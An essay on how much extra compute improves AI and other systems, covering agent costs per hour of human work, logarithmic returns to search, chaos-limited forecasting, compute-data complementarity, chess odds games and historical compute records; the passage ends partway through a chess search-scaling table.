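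Epoch AI also objects that a given level of ability becomes very roughly five to ten times cheaper each year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell rapidly, although they say much of the progress at the frontier depended on more expensive models. Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in prices, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

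Falling prices are compatible with Ord's view. The next gain at the frontier can cost several times as much as the last, even if the same ability sells for a fraction of that price a year later. The steep costs therefore fall most heavily on people who need the best available system immediately. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that this price gap will widen if computing capacity runs short, with frontier prices rising while most users move to cheaper models that soon catch up.

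### The hourly cost of an agent

METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by their time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. These horizons have grown exponentially, and in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asks whether the cost of reaching them has grown even faster. He divides what the agent costs to run on a task by the time the task would take a person, which gives the agent's cost per hour of human work.

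Ord used a METR chart showing how far each model's horizon extends as spending per task rises. At first, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon. The gains then shrink until the curve flattens. Ord calls the point where 10% more spending extends the horizon by 10% the sweet spot, because the hourly cost is lowest there. He puts the saturation point where 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%.

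The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rose sharply on tasks longer than the length at which each model was cheapest. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve flattened, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost roughly 25 times as much, which implies an average elasticity of task length with respect to cost of about 0.3 over that range.

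Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. If this continues, agents will be able to do long tasks some time before it makes economic sense to use them. But Ord had only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may have been several times too high. Ord called the evidence "moderate" in the essay, but in the later discussion thread he described it as weak evidence of a noisy trend.

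In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons an agent's costs may rise. The agent may be doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Only the second makes agents less competitive, and it can't go on for long once they cost as much as people.

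Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length up to a point, and then much faster. A more capable model moves that point towards longer tasks. He suspects that this shift accounts for most of the progress in 2025, although he illustrates the idea with invented data. He excepts the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more inference compute relative to human cost. Where answers are easy to check, he thinks extra compute can keep extending the horizon at a reduced rate, with perhaps eight times the compute needed to double it. That is an elasticity of one third, close to the GPT-5 figure.

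The two authors agree about the shape of each model's curve but disagree about whether new models mainly extend the part where further gains take little compute. A small set of old price estimates isn't enough to settle that disagreement.

### Why returns are often logarithmic

Oliver Sourbut tries to explain the pattern from first principles in *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*. He asks how far extra thinking can improve a decision if the thinker gets no new information.

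The simplest method is to generate N proposals and choose the best. If their quality follows a normal distribution and the chooser never makes a mistake, the expected results are:

| Attempts | Best attempt, in standard deviations above the average | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

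The gains shrink because very good attempts are extremely rare. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that an attempt scores more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2) when x is large. The best of N attempts will score near the level that one attempt in N exceeds, so x is approximately √(2 ln N), which grows even more slowly than the logarithm of N.

Sourbut proves a more general limit. Let X be the quality of one attempt, and let M(t) be the average of e^(tX) for some positive t. If M(t) is finite, then

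expected best of N ≤ (ln N + ln M(t)) / t.

The proof uses the fact that the largest of N positive numbers can't exceed their sum. The average of e^(t × best) is therefore at most N × M(t), and taking logarithms gives the bound. Any distribution whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast meets the condition, including the normal distribution. For all of these, the gain from choosing among more attempts grows at most logarithmically with their number.

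Sourbut thinks a system might do better by repeatedly improving its best proposal instead of starting again. The gain depends largely on how fast the improvements shrink. If the first round of revision adds 1 unit of quality, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then 10 rounds add 2.9 units, 100 add 5.2 and 1,000 add 7.5, so returns are again logarithmic. They would be proportionate only if every round helped as much as the first.

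Planning several moves ahead takes a lot of compute for a different reason. With b options at each move, there are b^d sequences of d moves, so looking one move further multiplies the work by b. With 30 options at each move, a search of a million sequences reaches about four moves ahead, and ten times the compute adds less than one more move. If every extra move of foresight is worth the same, the gains grow with the logarithm of compute.

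The number of possible combinations of ideas or ingredients explodes in the same way as the combinations get larger. There are 4,950 ways to choose two ingredients out of 100, and 161,700 ways to choose three. If each extra ingredient adds the same amount to a useful combination's value, searching for larger combinations also brings logarithmic returns. Forecasting chaotic systems further ahead also takes exponentially more effort, but mainly to measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

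Cotton-Barratt (2015) applies a related idea to whole fields in *The law of logarithmic returns*. He predicts logarithmic returns wherever people work on many unrelated problems, as in research, lobbying or industrial innovation. In a simple model of this, as many problems take 10 to 100 hours as take 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on up the scale. Each tenfold increase in the time people can spend on each problem therefore lets them solve the same number of additional problems.

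The outcome depends heavily on how the problems are distributed. Sourbut considers a thinker who has many lines of inquiry and starts with the most promising. If each is worth half as much as the one before, all of them together are worth less than twice the first, so progress stops well short of logarithmic growth. He admits that this model comes close to assuming its own conclusion. He similarly notes that the steady gains AI systems show per doubling of compute may depend on the scale chosen for the results.

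### What escapes the logarithm

The limit on choosing among proposals doesn't apply if the best ones are enormously better than the rest. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that an attempt's quality exceeds x falls as x^(−a), and the best of N attempts typically grows as N^(1/a). If a is 2, making a hundred times as many attempts typically gives a best result ten times as good, an elasticity of 0.5. Proportionate gains would require a to be 1, and extreme results would then be so common that the distribution has no finite mean.

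Whether a distribution counts as heavy-tailed depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the quality of research ideas is normally distributed, but each extra standard deviation makes an idea ten times as valuable. Going from 10 ideas to 10,000 improves the quality of the best idea by only 2.3 standard deviations, but typically makes it about 200 times as valuable. This is one way Ord's poor returns on quality could be consistent with good returns on real-world effects.

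Search can also avoid logarithmic returns if each extra move of lookahead adds more value than the last. If each extra move multiplies the plan's value by g and the work by b, value grows as a power of compute, with an exponent, or elasticity, of ln g / ln b. With 30 options per move, value would have to double with each extra move to give an elasticity of about 0.2, and rise 30-fold to give proportionate gains.

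Pruning, or discarding bad options early, reduces the number of options to search at each move. If a system can narrow 30 options to the best three each time, it can look about twelve moves ahead by searching a million sequences, instead of four. Each further move still triples the work, so pruning usually slows the exponential growth without ending it.

The number of tries stops growing exponentially with the number of steps only if the system can tell at each step which single option is right. If a lock opens only when all ten digits of its code are correct, there are 10 billion codes to try. If it also clicks whenever one digit is correct, a hundred tries are enough. Adding a digit multiplies the tries for the first lock by ten but adds at most ten for the second, so with feedback on each step the number of tries grows in proportion to the length of the code.

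All of this requires a verifier that can recognise a good answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in a thousand. With a perfect verifier, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of success, which is nearly a hundredfold gain, and enough further attempts make success almost certain. With no verifier, the model has to pick one of its answers at random, so its chance of success stays at 0.1%. If the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the answers it accepts are correct, because wrong attempts are so much more common. Beyond a few hundred attempts, more compute mostly produces more accepted answers, with the same low share of correct ones.

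Formal mathematics fits these conditions unusually well. A proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a system can keep only what works. But the checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Speeding up a program is similar, since a computer can time each version and test whether its output is still correct, although weak tests will pass some incorrect versions. In both cases, a system can still get stuck if no single step brings a measurable improvement.

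The value of compounds in drug discovery has a heavy tail, meaning that a few successful ones can be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. But simulations predict only imperfectly which candidates are best, and reliable evidence comes from slow trials in patients. Extra compute helps most when it improves the choice of which compounds to test. Once that choice is as good as the available data allow, the number of trials limits further gains.

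Business strategy and diplomacy usually lack both early feedback and a reliable verifier. An AI system could write a thousand negotiating plans overnight, and a few might be far better than the rest. The negotiators can use only one, and may never find out how the others would have done.

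## The view that the task environment decides what compute can buy

On the third view, compute helps a system make better use of the information and resources it has, so the value of compute depends on how much there is to use. For example, a company that wants to buy a rival can spend as long as it likes working out what to offer, but it won't learn the lowest price the rival would accept if only the rival's owner knows it. Supporters of this view hold that such situations are normal outside games and mathematics. Ord argues that further gains require very large amounts of compute. Supporters of the third view add that in many environments no amount of compute would produce them.

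The case rests on several separate limits, and people who accept one of them often reject another.

### Chaos and forecasting

The limit with the clearest mathematics is chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If λ is the rate of growth, an initial error grows by a factor of e^(λt) after time t. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, which gives

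forecast range = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

If errors double every two days (λ ≈ 0.35 per day), measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. Extending the forecast by a month would take measurements about 33,000 times as precise as the original ones.

The returns to better measurement are therefore logarithmic, and the returns to compute can be worse. More compute reduces errors in the calculation, for example by letting a weather model divide the air into smaller cells. It can also make better use of existing measurements. But once most of the remaining error comes from the instruments, only better instruments will help.

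Heninger and Johnson (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI, apply this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to an imaginary system with unlimited compute, bound only by the laws of physics. A task can leave little room for improvement on human performance because it is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because even the best possible performance is poor. They put long-range prediction of chaotic systems in the second group. They write that weather simulations looking more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments could extend that limit, but heat and quantum effects always leave some uncertainty at very small scales, and chaos eventually makes it large.

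According to AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces, since 5^12 is about 244 million. Even if a player could launch the ball a thousand times more precisely, the prediction would hold for only about four more bounces.

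Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often stable, so a forecaster who can't say what will happen on a given day may still know how often it happens. In more complicated systems, the statistics themselves can shift unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they say it is still an open question how much chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain.

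The usual reply is that a system can often achieve its goal without predicting much. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, points out that professionals play pinball extremely well. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so the ball spends little time among the disks. The article had already made this point in a footnote.

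Frequent correction helps too. A player aiming 12 bounces ahead must cope with a 244-million-fold growth in error, but a machine that could nudge the ball after every bounce would face only a fivefold growth each time. The commenter's example is a fusion reactor, where the plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems didn't hold it in place. Even if nobody can steer a hurricane, governments can reduce the damage by changing taxes and insurance decades ahead, so that fewer people build houses on the coast. Another contributor, in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, would ask a capable system for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

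*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if plans need predictions and chaos is everywhere, the argument from chaos would rule out human planning too. Since humans can plan, a sceptic has to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which nobody has done.

These replies are convincing against the claim that chaos severely limits what a system can achieve, but less convincing as an argument for the value of more compute. According to the LessWrong commenter, the plasma controllers work because they are fast, although they aren't very smart, and they need sensors and magnets around the plasma. The commenter describes speed of control, quality of prediction and power to intervene as substitutes for one another. A system that can act only slowly or weakly would therefore have to predict further ahead, where chaos makes each gain so hard to achieve.

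### Forecasting human events

Human lives are hard to predict even with a great deal of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades and eviction. They had about 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in two of the outcomes and about 5% in the other four, which was only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

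More compute would probably not have helped much, since complex methods gained little over simple ones on the same data. But the result doesn't explain why accuracy was so limited. The survey may have missed important causes, in which case a better survey would help. Or the outcomes may have depended on events that hadn't happened yet when the children were nine, in which case nobody could have collected the necessary information in time.

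A common way to score forecasts shows what such a ceiling does to the value of better reasoning. Suppose the available evidence supports a probability p that an event will happen, and a forecaster says q. If the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is a floor that no forecaster with this evidence can beat on average, like the floor under a language model's loss. If p is 70%, the average penalty is 0.25 for always saying 50%, 0.22 for saying 60%, and 0.21 for reasoning perfectly. Only new evidence that moved p closer to 0 or 1 could remove most of the remaining penalty. More compute can sometimes help find that evidence, for instance by letting a model process many more documents than a person could read, provided that someone has written the evidence down.

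AI forecasters have improved a great deal since 2020. By late 2026, one had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which entrants forecast real-world events. This is strong evidence against the idea that forecasting human affairs needs a human intuition that machines lack. It is weaker evidence about how accurate forecasts can get, because a tournament ranks entrants against one another, and a small advantage can win even if everyone is close to the best possible score.

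In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer, and also those so uncertain that even sophisticated statistics can't beat random guesses. Effort helps most in what he calls the "Goldilocks zone" between them. This is close to the idea of a responsive range. AI forecasting could improve on questions in the middle while barely improving on questions at either end.

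Even a firm limit on how well a system can predict people wouldn't necessarily limit how well it competes against them. The LessWrong commenter recalls that as AlphaZero became stronger, it eventually got worse at predicting who would win games between human professionals, though it could still beat them easily. But a Go system can choose moves that work against any reply, while a politician or a salesperson usually depends on how particular people respond.

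### When compute outruns data

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. With compute C and data D, it is

output = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × D^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on compute. How easily one input can replace the other depends on ρ, through the elasticity of substitution σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. If σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

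The table starts with one unit of each input, gives them equal weight, and then raises compute while data stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the compute | With 100 times | With unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

In the first row, 1% more compute initially raises output by 0.5%. After compute has grown tenfold, another 1% raises output by only 0.09%, and after it has grown a hundredfold, by 0.01%. The system therefore seems to respond well to compute at first and then hardly at all, although the task has not changed. If data also grew tenfold each time, output would grow tenfold too.

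The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models is much like the first row. About a third of Chinchilla's excess loss comes from the model's limited size and the rest from the limited amount of text, so making the model infinitely large without adding text would remove only that third.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied the related question of how much research progress depends on compute and how much on the researchers. They collected 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated each team's scientific ability from its members' publication records. They measured progress by how much each model improved on the usual baseline, using a scale based on the odds of a correct answer. One per cent more compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and one per cent more scientific ability with about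 0.28–0.30%. At that rate, a team of the same ability with ten times the compute would make progress about 40–50% faster.

Their main model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, as in the second row of the table, and they report that a separate check supports this. If they are right, a shortage of researchers slows progress but doesn't set a limit on what compute can do. This counts against the strict version of the environmental view, at least for this kind of research. But Besiroglu and colleagues needed tasks with objective scores, which they note are hard to define in some areas of AI. Their two tests also had plenty of labelled examples (one of them, ImageNet, has 1.28 million training images), so the study can't show what happens when data is scarce.

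### Skills that need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this kind of data doesn't exist for most valuable work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects that AI systems confined to a data centre could automate AI research and keep raising their own test scores without becoming much better at running a company or designing drones.

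Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise. The internet contains a huge number of programs, and writing a program means producing text, so a model that learns to predict this text also learns much of the work of programming. For most jobs, people have left descriptions and advice but few records of the work itself. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can learn from a politician's biography how a writer describes a campaign, but it gets no practice at winning votes.

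There is clearly enough text. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker takes in about two million tokens a year, so a trillion tokens is half a million years' worth. But workers also try things and see what happens, and most of that experience is never written down.

Reed considers three ways around this. Models might learn from far fewer examples, but he replies that this can't help if there are none. They might practise in simulations, but a simulation has to correctly reproduce how voters or customers would react, and people may reveal what they want only when they face a real choice. Finally, a system could learn quickly on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a good method for this without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

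Reed's answer on examples works only if the relevant information is absent. A biography contains many of the decisions in a campaign and their results, though not all, and a good learner might combine thousands of such accounts. Models can also learn to write contracts or notice weak arguments, which are useful skills in many jobs, without a perfect simulation of customers. Reed admits that training on one kind of task may carry over to others better than he assumes. His strongest evidence is that companies still build practice tasks one at a time. According to Mechanize, a company that makes them, a single engineer can spend a week building a task that fixes one observed weakness in a model.

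Reed's argument also implies more of a limit on how fast AI can advance than on what it can eventually do. He doesn't rule out superintelligence, and he expects systems to gain the missing experience as businesses use them. If that is right, compute and deployment are complements. A company that doubled its compute without gaining access to new kinds of work would see diminishing returns. A company with many customers who share their data would get more out of the same chips.

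### Chess with missing pieces

A system can have all the relevant information and still lack the means to win. The pseudonymous blogger titotal tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of its pieces removed. He estimates his rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549, which would give him roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game.

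He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen. He avoided complicated positions and exchanged pieces whenever he could, because each exchange made his extra queen more important. He still won easily when he gave Stockfish more time and a deeper search. When Stockfish played without two bishops, it won two games and lost two. When it played without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before he got a draw, and he needed some 30 more games to win one.

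If two bishops really made the match even, they made up for a rating gap of about 2,450 points. At the rate Thompson and colleagues found for chess programs, closing that gap with compute alone would take about ten billion times as much computing power. Four games are far too few to trust the exact figure, but the queen games support the idea that a modest material advantage can outweigh an enormous difference in playing strength.

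However, Stockfish plays as if its opponent will always find good replies. In a position that is lost against perfect play, it may therefore reject tricky lines that a weak player would get wrong. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, have built versions for playing with missing pieces. These versions look for positions where a human is likely to make mistakes.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Leela played 31 games without a rook against people with an average rating of 2,166, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money, while Leela played quickly on one home computer, up to 12 games at a time. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%. In faster games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39,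 drew 11 and lost 9. The developers say that even without its queen, Leela is an even match in fast games for someone close to international master strength, which is far above titotal's level.

So the blogger's results partly reflect a program that wasn't designed for the situation. Better methods moved the point at which material beats skill but did not remove it. Leela Chess Zero's developers estimate that in slow games, a player rated about 2,400 should hold it to an even score when it starts without a rook, and a player rated about 2,600 when it starts without a knight. Both ratings are far below those of the best programs. A perfect opponent with an extra rook would beat Leela however long it searched, so further search helps only because opponents make mistakes. The developers seem to have noticed this. They recently changed the program to search more once a position is no longer objectively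 lost, and they credit search changes for most of the recent progress.

How much a missing piece matters also depends on the players. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish 11 play itself at 20 search depths with 21 combinations of missing pieces. He found that a missing piece lowered the rating of shallow searches more than that of deep ones. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, reports the opposite among humans, estimating that a missing knight offsets about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master but only about 600 when that player is rated 1,800. Hintze warns that his conversion to ordinary ratings took a lot of curve-fitting and that programs don't play like people. Because the number of rating points a piece is worth varies even within chess, these figures can't be applied to business or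 war.

Outside chess, a capable system might also get more resources by earning money, finding allies or inventing something. titotal agrees that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side, but argues that the other side can still win if its advantage in resources is large enough.

### Long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman use several of these limits to argue that AI will be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a ten-year company strategy can't be tested this way, and its results depend on many people who are hard to predict. Barak and Edelman expect sophisticated methods to have a large advantage over simple ones at short horizons. They expect that advantage to shrink as the horizon grows, until both do little better than a rule of thumb.

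Training for long tasks is also harder. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system is rewarded only for reaching the end, it succeeds in 60% of ten-step attempts but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't repeat last year with a different strategy. The difficulty doesn't always grow this fast, however. Hilton and colleagues (2023), quoted in the LessWrong discussion of pinball, found that the number of training examples needed is a fixed number plus a number proportional to the horizon's length.

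As evidence from human careers, Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
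| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

One argument for this view is that if fast information processing were the key to running a company, chief executives would score in the top 0.1% of the population. Instead, they score lower than doctors, though those at large companies earn about three times as much as doctors.

In the same table, executives of larger companies score higher and earn more, which is evidence for the other side. A modest average score also doesn't show that the skill has little value. Suppose a job depends equally on five unrelated traits, and companies hire people who are three standard deviations above the mean on the total. Those people would average only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, even though improving any of the traits would help equally. The scores also come from the narrow range of human ability, so they can't show what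 a system far outside that range would do.

Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Reinforcement learning has since produced reasoning models, which have improved mostly on tasks with clear answers. Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons is still plausible. They mainly claim that an AI with long-term plans would have little advantage over people who use AI for short-term work, because those people would have most of the same abilities. This could be true even if AI were good at strategy.

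Returns can also shrink even when predictions keep improving. Suppose an insurer charges $100,000 for a policy that pays out $1 million and becomes steadily better at choosing customers who won't claim. If 10% of them claim, it breaks even. Its expected profit per policy is $90,000 if 1% claim, $99,000 if 0.1% claim and $99,900 if 0.01% claim. Each tenfold cut in the claim rate adds a tenth as much profit as the one before. If each cut also needs several times more compute, the insurer will soon have no reason to buy it.

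That result depends on the fixed price, which keeps profit from rising above $100,000. Sinha and colleagues calculated that when any mistake would ruin a long task, every tenfold cut in errors makes the feasible task about ten times longer. The same improvement in prediction can therefore be nearly worthless in one environment and very valuable in another.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of these limits but expects rapid progress anyway. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asks what else is needed for more intelligence to be useful. Experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some fields lack data, and particle physicists would need larger accelerators to get more. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and human habits restrict what people can do, and physical laws can't be broken. Amodei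 thinks intelligence will gradually provide ways around the other constraints, and that AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade.

Vaccines show both why he is hopeful and why his hope might be difficult to realize. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion of pinball says that people can now design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. If those later steps take a year, making the design instant would shorten the whole process by about 0.5%. A better design could save more time because large effects are easier to detect, and in a simple trial, doubling the size of a treatment's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. But directly observing whether protection lasts five years would still take five years.

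## The long record in chess, Go, weather, protein folding and oil exploration

Thompson and colleagues collected decades of records on computing power and results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They report that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields, and that each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same gain in performance.

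### Five sets of records

The chess data match programs' ratings from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each program could examine per second. The ratings come from games against people until 2006, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship, because people could no longer compete. The Go data start in 1990, and the ratings depend on the rank of each program's human opponents and on any handicap stones.

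The average error in forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, according to data from NOAA, the US weather agency. Halving the size of a weather model's cells in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Forecasters also run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the computation by 50 to 100.

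A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape. In a regular competition called CASP, research groups predict the shapes of proteins, and the organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the shape measured in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues used the hardest category, in which predictors have no similar protein as a template.

For oil, Thompson and colleagues measured how often BP's exploratory offshore wells struck oil. Companies choose where to drill by sending sound waves into the rock and computing its structure from the echoes. Drilling gets harder over time as companies use up the easy sites, so the researchers first removed this trend from the success rate.

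| Field | Observations | Change with ten times the compute | Elasticity | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 0.05 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 0.05 | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | error 0.33°F lower | −0.04 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 0.04 | 87% |
| Drilling success at BP | 33 | 43 more percentage points | 0.11 | 85% |

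For forecasts four to seven days ahead, ten times the compute went with errors 0.30 to 0.36°F lower.

The third column is based on logarithmic returns, and the fourth on a power law fitted to the same data. The logarithmic curve fits somewhat better for chess and drilling, the power law fits better for Go, and the two fit about equally well for weather and protein folding. The records don't show which curve is right, but both curves imply that a given improvement takes a large multiple of the compute.

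### What the elasticities mean

The elasticity for three-day forecasts is −0.0355 before rounding. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.0355), or about 0.92, which would reduce an average error of 3.0°F to about 2.8°F. Halving the error would take about 300 million times the compute. The historical record roughly matches this. Between 1972 and 2017 the error fell by 47%, while NOAA's computing power grew by an average of about 50% a year, or about a hundred-million-fold in total.

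The drilling figure is the highest of the five and probably the least reliable. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that should have added about 230 points to the success rate. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that drilling with a fixed amount of compute got harder by 14 points a year, which would have taken away nearly 300. Both totals exceed 100 points, the most a success rate can change. BP's compute grew so steadily that a regression can't easily separate its effect from that of time, so large errors in the two estimates could cancel out. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

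The elasticities of 0.05 for chess and Go are misleading for a different reason: an Elo rating is already a logarithm. The elasticity of playing strength is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute divided by 400, which is about 0.6 for both games. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Thompson co-wrote, treats the chess and Go results as a power law in playing strength.

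Controlled experiments give similar or higher values. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros found an elasticity of 0.55 with respect to training compute in both Connect Four and Pentago. They calculate that Jones's results for Hex imply about 1.3, which is better than proportionate. They don't know why Hex differs, but suggest the type of game or the network's design may matter.

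The value of a stronger chess program depends on what people want from it. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from further compute. Spending on chess hardware changed accordingly. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of the leading systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played Kasparov, and has fallen since.

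Temperature errors and protein scores, unlike Elo ratings, aren't logarithms of some more natural quantity, so the low returns in weather forecasting and protein folding are harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale.

### Compute and everything else that improved

The figures of 49% to 94% measure how closely results fit a line when plotted against compute. They don't separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements over the same years. In weather forecasting, for example, satellites, measuring instruments and the equations in the models also got better. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm, so forecast errors would probably fit a line about as well if they were plotted against the year instead of compute.

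Thompson and colleagues give two main reasons to think that compute caused the gains. First, engineers test this directly. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson explains that weather forecasters confirm that running a model for twice as long improves its predictions, then buy a machine fast enough to finish the longer run on time. In chess, Deep Blue's designers expected 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the historical record. Second, the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and would have had little reason to do so if older machines did as well.

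These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they are weaker evidence of how much. A stricter test is whether larger increases in compute from one observation to the next go with larger increases in performance. This removes any upward trend that compute and performance share.

| Field | Gain per tenfold compute, whole record | Gain per tenfold compute, from successive changes |
|---|---|---|
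| Chess | 242 Elo points | 93 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 209 Elo points |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33°F | 0.21°F |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Drilling success at BP | 43 percentage points | 22 percentage points |

The protein result comes from only four differences. In this test, changes in compute account for just 3% of the variation in chess and have no statistically clear effect on weather forecasts four to seven days ahead. Thompson and colleagues reply that the test is too demanding, because designers may need time to make full use of new hardware. That is fair, but it also means much of the gain depends on the designers. Thompson tells MIT News that forecasters constantly redesign their methods to exploit 10 or 100 times the computing power, rather than just running an old program on a faster machine.

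The long-run figures therefore reflect the combined effect of more compute and redesign. They may be a reasonable guide to how fast a field will improve if both continue, but they probably overstate what an owner would gain by buying ten times as many chips and changing nothing else.

In chess, the effects of better programs and faster hardware can be hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. Yet in their regression, factors other than compute account for only 12% of the variation in ratings. These results can both hold if programs and hardware improved at about the same time, because a regression will then attribute much of the programs' effect to the hardware.

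### Doubling a chess program's search

A tester can measure the effect of compute alone by playing two copies of the same program against each other and letting one search more. Laskos did this in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* with Houdini 3, then one of the strongest chess programs. In every match, one copy could examine twice as many positions per move as its opponent. The early matches had about 5,000 games each and the last three about 1,000.

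| Positions per move | Elo gain | Games drawn | Wins for each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 |
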